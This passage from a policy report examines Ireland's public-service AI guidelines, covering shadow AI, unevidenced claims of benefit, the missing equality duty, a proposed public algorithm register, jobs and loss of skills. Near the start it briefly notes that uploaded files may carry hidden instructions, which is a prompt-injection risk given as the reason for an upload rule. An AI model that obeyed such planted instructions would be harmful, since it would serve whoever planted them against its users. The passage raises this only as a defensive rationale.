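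These limits rule out more work than they first appear to. Many letters from TDs concern a constituent's own case, so an official couldn't paste such a letter into this assistant even if the department allowed AI drafts. Staff may also upload only documents they have inspected in full, because a file from outside may contain hidden instructions. This rule protects the department but removes much of the benefit of having AI summarise a long document that nobody has time to read.

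The department in the example logs every prompt and output, and its security team reviews the log monthly for signs of misuse. If someone pastes in personal data against the rules, the log will contain that data too, so the department needs to control who can read the log.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or a security review. An official who pastes a draft into a free chatbot on a personal phone is using shadow AI, even if the draft contains nothing sensitive.

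The NCSC's survey for its risk assessment provides weak Irish evidence on shadow AI. Only 12 of the 77 people invited replied, from eight departments and four agencies. Seven of them were very concerned about shadow AI and four were somewhat concerned, which together is more than 90% of respondents. People who worry about AI security may have been more likely to reply. The survey also measured concern, so it can't show how many public servants use unapproved tools.

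Uneven access is a likely cause. In half of the organisations in the same survey, only some staff could use cloud-based language models, and the NCSC warns that such gaps can increase shadow AI. Outright bans may do the same, because staff can still use chatbots on their own phones. According to The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025), a TD who collected replies from 58 public bodies in early 2025 found "an abundance of caution", with some ruling out AI in any circumstances. The Department of Defence told eolas Magazine that official devices block AI tools by default.

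Sanchez-Graells supports restricting access by default but accepts that this will be hard to monitor and enforce. He also warns that when suppliers add AI features to software a public body already uses, staff may use unassessed AI without having looked for it.

The NCSC recommends providing an approved tool and then checking whether staff switch to it. In the worked example, the department checks its systems for unapproved AI services every month. The NCSC also asks whether a system's developers find out when users bypass it. For instance, if staff keep using a free chatbot for translations, the approved tool may translate badly, and more training on the usage policy won't fix that.

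## How the guidelines have worked so far and what critics say

No one appears to have published an audit or survey of how many public bodies follow the 2025 guidelines. Most of the evidence consists of examples of AI systems that the Department and ministers have chosen to praise. These examples show that public bodies use AI, but not whether the guidelines made any of it safer or more useful.

A 2026 survey by Trinity College Dublin and Microsoft found AI tools in active use at 36% of public organisations and 43% of private ones. Adoption surveys like this don't show whether public bodies follow the guidelines, since a body can actively use AI without ever having filled in a Canvas. Microsoft also sells AI tools, so it has an interest in how organisations see their own progress.

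### Results claimed for particular systems

At the launch in May 2025, the Department said that Revenue, the tax authority, was using language models to route taxpayers' queries, "ensuring faster and more accurate responses". St Vincent's University Hospital was exploring whether AI could help staff perform heart ultrasound scans and so reduce waiting times. Sheehan reports both examples without figures or a comparison with the old way of working.

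A year later the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, described the hospital's work more confidently. In *Speech by Taoiseach Micheál Martin at the Fórsa Biennial Conference* (2026), he said "we have seen how AI can assist with diagnostic imaging" at St Vincent's, and that AI can reduce processing times for agricultural grants. Martin gave no figures either, so the speech doesn't show what the hospital had achieved over that year. The claim about grants needs particular care because the agriculture department describes SmartText as a tool for finding data breaches.

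Each claim is easy enough to test if the body kept records from before it introduced AI:

| System | Claimed benefit | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue's query routing | Faster and more accurate responses | Share of queries that reach the right team first time; time to a final answer |
| Heart scans at St Vincent's | Shorter waiting times | Scans per day; repeat scans; missed abnormalities; time from referral to result |
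| Agricultural grant applications | Shorter processing times | Days from application to decision; errors that staff find later |

The hospital would need several figures because a faster task doesn't always shorten a queue. Suppose AI cuts a scan from 45 minutes to 36. Someone who scans for six hours a day can then see ten patients instead of eight. But if the cardiologists can interpret only eight scans a day, patients will wait just as long for a result.

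The National Transport Authority example at least includes a figure, a reported 54% time saving, but no error rate. The Department asks public bodies for a comparison with the status quo, and it could reasonably hold its own examples to the same standard.

### The missing equality and human rights duty

The most specific criticism of the guidelines comes from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), which wrote to the Department about them on 13 October 2025. IHREC (2025) says that the guidelines make no reference to public bodies' statutory duty on equality and human rights, and calls the omission "extremely concerning" because the duty covers how public bodies buy, design and use AI.

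Under section 42 of the 2014 act, a public body must have regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, promote equality of opportunity, and protect the human rights of its staff and the people it serves. It must also set out the relevant issues in its strategic plan and report on them every year.

The guidelines partly overlap with the duty. One of the seven principles concerns non-discrimination, and Emer Higgins, the minister of state for digitalisation, promised at the launch that public bodies would protect people's rights "at every step". But a project team could follow the whole document and still overlook the duty, which legally binds its employer. The duty also applies to everything a public body does, while a team fills in a Canvas for one system. A body might introduce three systems, for applications, queries and appeals, that are each acceptable alone but together shut out people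 who can't use a computer.

Public bodies can make up for the omission by adding the duty to their Canvas and covering AI in their annual reports. IHREC's letter was about the guidelines as they stood in October 2025, so readers of any later version may want to check whether it includes the duty before repeating the criticism.

IHREC also reports that 68% of people surveyed were concerned about how the government and public services use AI. This doesn't show that anyone has been harmed, but greater public trust is one of the guidelines' stated aims, and asking the same question every year would be a fair way to check progress.

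### A public register and annual reports

In October 2025, Joe O'Brien, director of the campaign group the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), told the Oireachtas committee on AI that the state should be clearer about how it decides to use algorithms in public services and how it will inform the people affected, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025). The guidelines cover both points on paper, with a decision framework for choosing when to use AI and a transparency principle that requires public bodies to inform people. But the public can't see whether a particular body has followed either. The ICCL therefore asked for a central public register of every algorithmic system that public bodies use.

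The committee's nine TDs and five senators come from across the political spectrum, its chair wrote in The Journal. It adopted the idea in its first report in December 2025. Each entry would name the system's developer, deployer and vendor, William Fry reports. It would also give the procurement cost, performance measures and the findings of any assessment before launch. The committee also wanted every public body or semi-state company that uses AI in public services to publish an annual, evidence-based report on the benefits, the disadvantages and any inequalities it had identified.

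A register would make it much easier to audit the guidelines. An auditor who finds ten completed Canvases can't tell whether a public body has ten AI systems or a hundred. A register would also help people who suspect that an algorithm played a part in refusing them a grant. Annual reports could show whether a system still works well several years after launch. But each body would be reporting on itself, with little incentive to look hard for inequalities that it would then have to publish.

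There are reasonable objections to a register. Small public bodies would have to keep their entries up to date, and detailed entries could help an attacker choose a target. The government could address the security risk by withholding technical details. The AI Act will also provide some of what a register would. Once its high-risk duties begin, public bodies must register their high-risk uses in an EU database, although the public won't be able to see entries on policing and migration. Revenue's query routing would probably not appear there, because sorting letters is unlikely to count as high-risk.

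The government's February 2026 strategy, published two months after the committee's report, relied on the NCSC's security assessment for assurance. That assessment does not show citizens which systems a public body runs.

### Jobs and human decisions

Unions have objected mostly to what AI may do to their members' work, and less to the guidelines themselves. Fórsa, which calls itself the main public service union, welcomed the emphasis on trust and rights. But its national secretary, Catherine Keogh, raised concerns about bias, data privacy and the surveillance of workers, according to Shanahan, in *AI use in public services should prioritise public safety and trust*. Keogh added that people who use public services reasonably expect to be able to talk to a real person. The transparency principle doesn't require this, so a public body can tell visitors that they are talking to a chatbot without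 offering them a person to talk to instead.

The Association of Higher Civil and Public Servants, which represents senior staff, considered several motions on AI at its 2025 conference. Sheehan reports that all acknowledged AI's benefits, but they raised concerns about retraining and about AI replacing members' current positions. A motion before Fórsa's health division warned of "economic instability and social inequality" if AI displaced jobs, and called for a structure to consult members across the health service.

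Ministers have offered reassurance about human oversight and jobs. In May 2025, Jack Chambers, the public expenditure minister, said that the guidelines placed the human firmly in the process, and Higgins promised strong human oversight and lower costs. In May 2026, Martin told Fórsa, "This is not about replacing people", and in October he said that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026).

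Human oversight doesn't protect jobs, however. In the invented grants example, staff spend 200 hours reviewing the 800 applications the system flags. They would need 2,500 hours to assess all 10,000 at the same speed. If the system approves the other 9,200, a person still decides every refusal, but staff do 92% less assessment work.

Martin's promise about displacement could still hold. The public service has gained more than 67,000 full-time equivalent workers since 2020, and staff who spend less time on applications could move to other work. But a department can also reduce its staff without displacing anybody by leaving posts empty as people retire. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, was blunter about the wider labour market a few days before Martin's October statement, saying that in various areas "it won't take as many humans", according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh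 Smyth* (2026). To check Martin's promise, unions will need figures on recruitment at each grade as well as on redundancies.

The union Fórsa has turned to pay talks for firmer protection, since it can hold the government to a negotiated agreement more easily than to advisory guidelines. Its general secretary, Kevin Callinan, argued in the Irish Examiner's *AI won’t decide Ireland’s future, workers will* that the next public service agreement should include a negotiated approach to AI, with workers sharing the gains, which could mean better conditions or more time off. He cited research among 14,000 Fórsa members, who felt as strongly about flexible work and a shorter working week as about pay. Shanahan reports in *Conference Opens* that the union's executive then put a motion to its 2026 conference calling for AI clauses in the talks.

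By November 2026 the government wanted to use the €5 billion pay agreement to drive digital transformation, according to The Irish Times' *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation* (2026). The agreement also provides for new rosters, in some cases over a seven-day week, so staff who want to know how AI will change their working conditions should read it as well as the guidelines.

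The Irish Congress of Trade Unions, led by Owen Reidy, planned to warn politicians in October 2026 that "catastrophising" about job losses from AI would undermine attempts to improve job quality, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026). Reidy wanted workers to have a central role in the changes.

### Over-reliance and loss of skills

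Staff who rely on AI can lose the ability to do their jobs without it. The health regulator, HIQA, addressed this loss of skills in guidance in July 2026. It matters for the public service guidelines because human oversight only works if the reviewer can recognise a wrong result. An official who has assessed a thousand grant applications without AI can recognise an unusual but valid one, but a recruit who has only ever accepted or rejected the system's flags may not be able to.

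Health unions have raised a related worry about the health service's AI strategy. Ashley Connolly, who heads Fórsa's health division, told RTÉ that patient care needs "effective human oversight" as AI advances. The Department of Health acknowledged concerns about staff engagement, training and oversight, and welcomed the unions' input.

Training new staff on AI tools won't solve the problem if they never learn the underlying work. A public body could have everyone handle some cases without AI each month, then compare the results. It should subtract the time this takes from any time savings it reports.

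### Criticism of wider AI policy

Some prominent criticism from the same groups concerns other parts of Irish AI policy, mainly who should regulate AI and how strictly, and better guidelines wouldn't answer it. The ICCL wanted an independent AI Office with its own budget and commissioner. IHREC warned in *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026) that the government's plans for the 2026 AI bill risked creating a system of oversight that wasn't independent enough. Its chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, had earlier told the Oireachtas committee to be wary of a "self-interested, anti-regulation discourse", as The Irish Times' *AI use in public services carries ‘high risks’, committee hears* (2025) reports.

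Callinan's complaint about the health service relates more directly to the guidelines. Thirty organisations contributed to its AI strategy, but none represented workers, he said in The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). Under the guidelines' seven principles, people with a stake in an AI system should take part throughout its life. The health service may not have breached this principle, since a strategy isn't a system, but it missed an early chance to hear from the staff who will have to use the systems it buys.

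### Coordination and pace

The Oireachtas committee also called for an immediate, coordinated approach across all of government, led by the AI Office, according to RTÉ's *Committee calls for 'immediate, coordinated, all-of-Government approach' to AI*. The National Economic and Social Council (NESC), which advises the Taoiseach, took up similar concerns in April 2026. The Taoiseach's most senior official chairs NESC, and its listed members include Callinan and Reidy, alongside employers and farmers. It is hardly an outside critic, so its recommendations are a fair guide to what these groups can agree on.

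In *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026), NESC argues that public bodies and other organisations should start from a clearly defined need and turn ethical principles into practical tools. The decision framework and the Canvas try to do this. NESC also wants widespread AI literacy and public debate about which uses people would not accept. The guidelines can support training, but a project team can't decide on its own which uses society should rule out.

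NESC's remaining recommendation is that the government should look ahead to new technology, monitor AI continuously and change policy in response to evidence. The current approach is weak here because the Department asks each public body to evaluate its own systems, and unless the bodies share their results, one may repeat another's mistakes. The government welcomed NESC's report when it was published.

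The NESC report's account of AI is already out of date. It named GPT-5.2, from December 2025, as OpenAI's newest model, and described AI agents as still failing frequently and dependent on human oversight. The guidelines are almost a year older than the report, so public bodies that plan to use agents will also need the NCSC's 2026 advice.

Some of the coordination has since moved to the centre of government. Martin proposed to chair a new cabinet committee on the regulation and effects of AI, in addition to the planned AI Advisory Unit, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026).

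In November 2026, ministers received advice that AI should prompt a rethink of how government operates (*AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, The Irish Times, 2026). This fits NESC's view that public bodies should do more than automate established practices, but it fits less well with the decision framework, in which a team starts with a need and the option of doing nothing. If ministers have already decided to redesign a service around AI, the team can't seriously recommend leaving the service unchanged.

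A redesign would also make results harder to measure. If a department merges three grant schemes and introduces AI in the same month, it won't know which change shortened the wait. It could find out by merging the schemes first, recording how long applications take, and then introducing AI.
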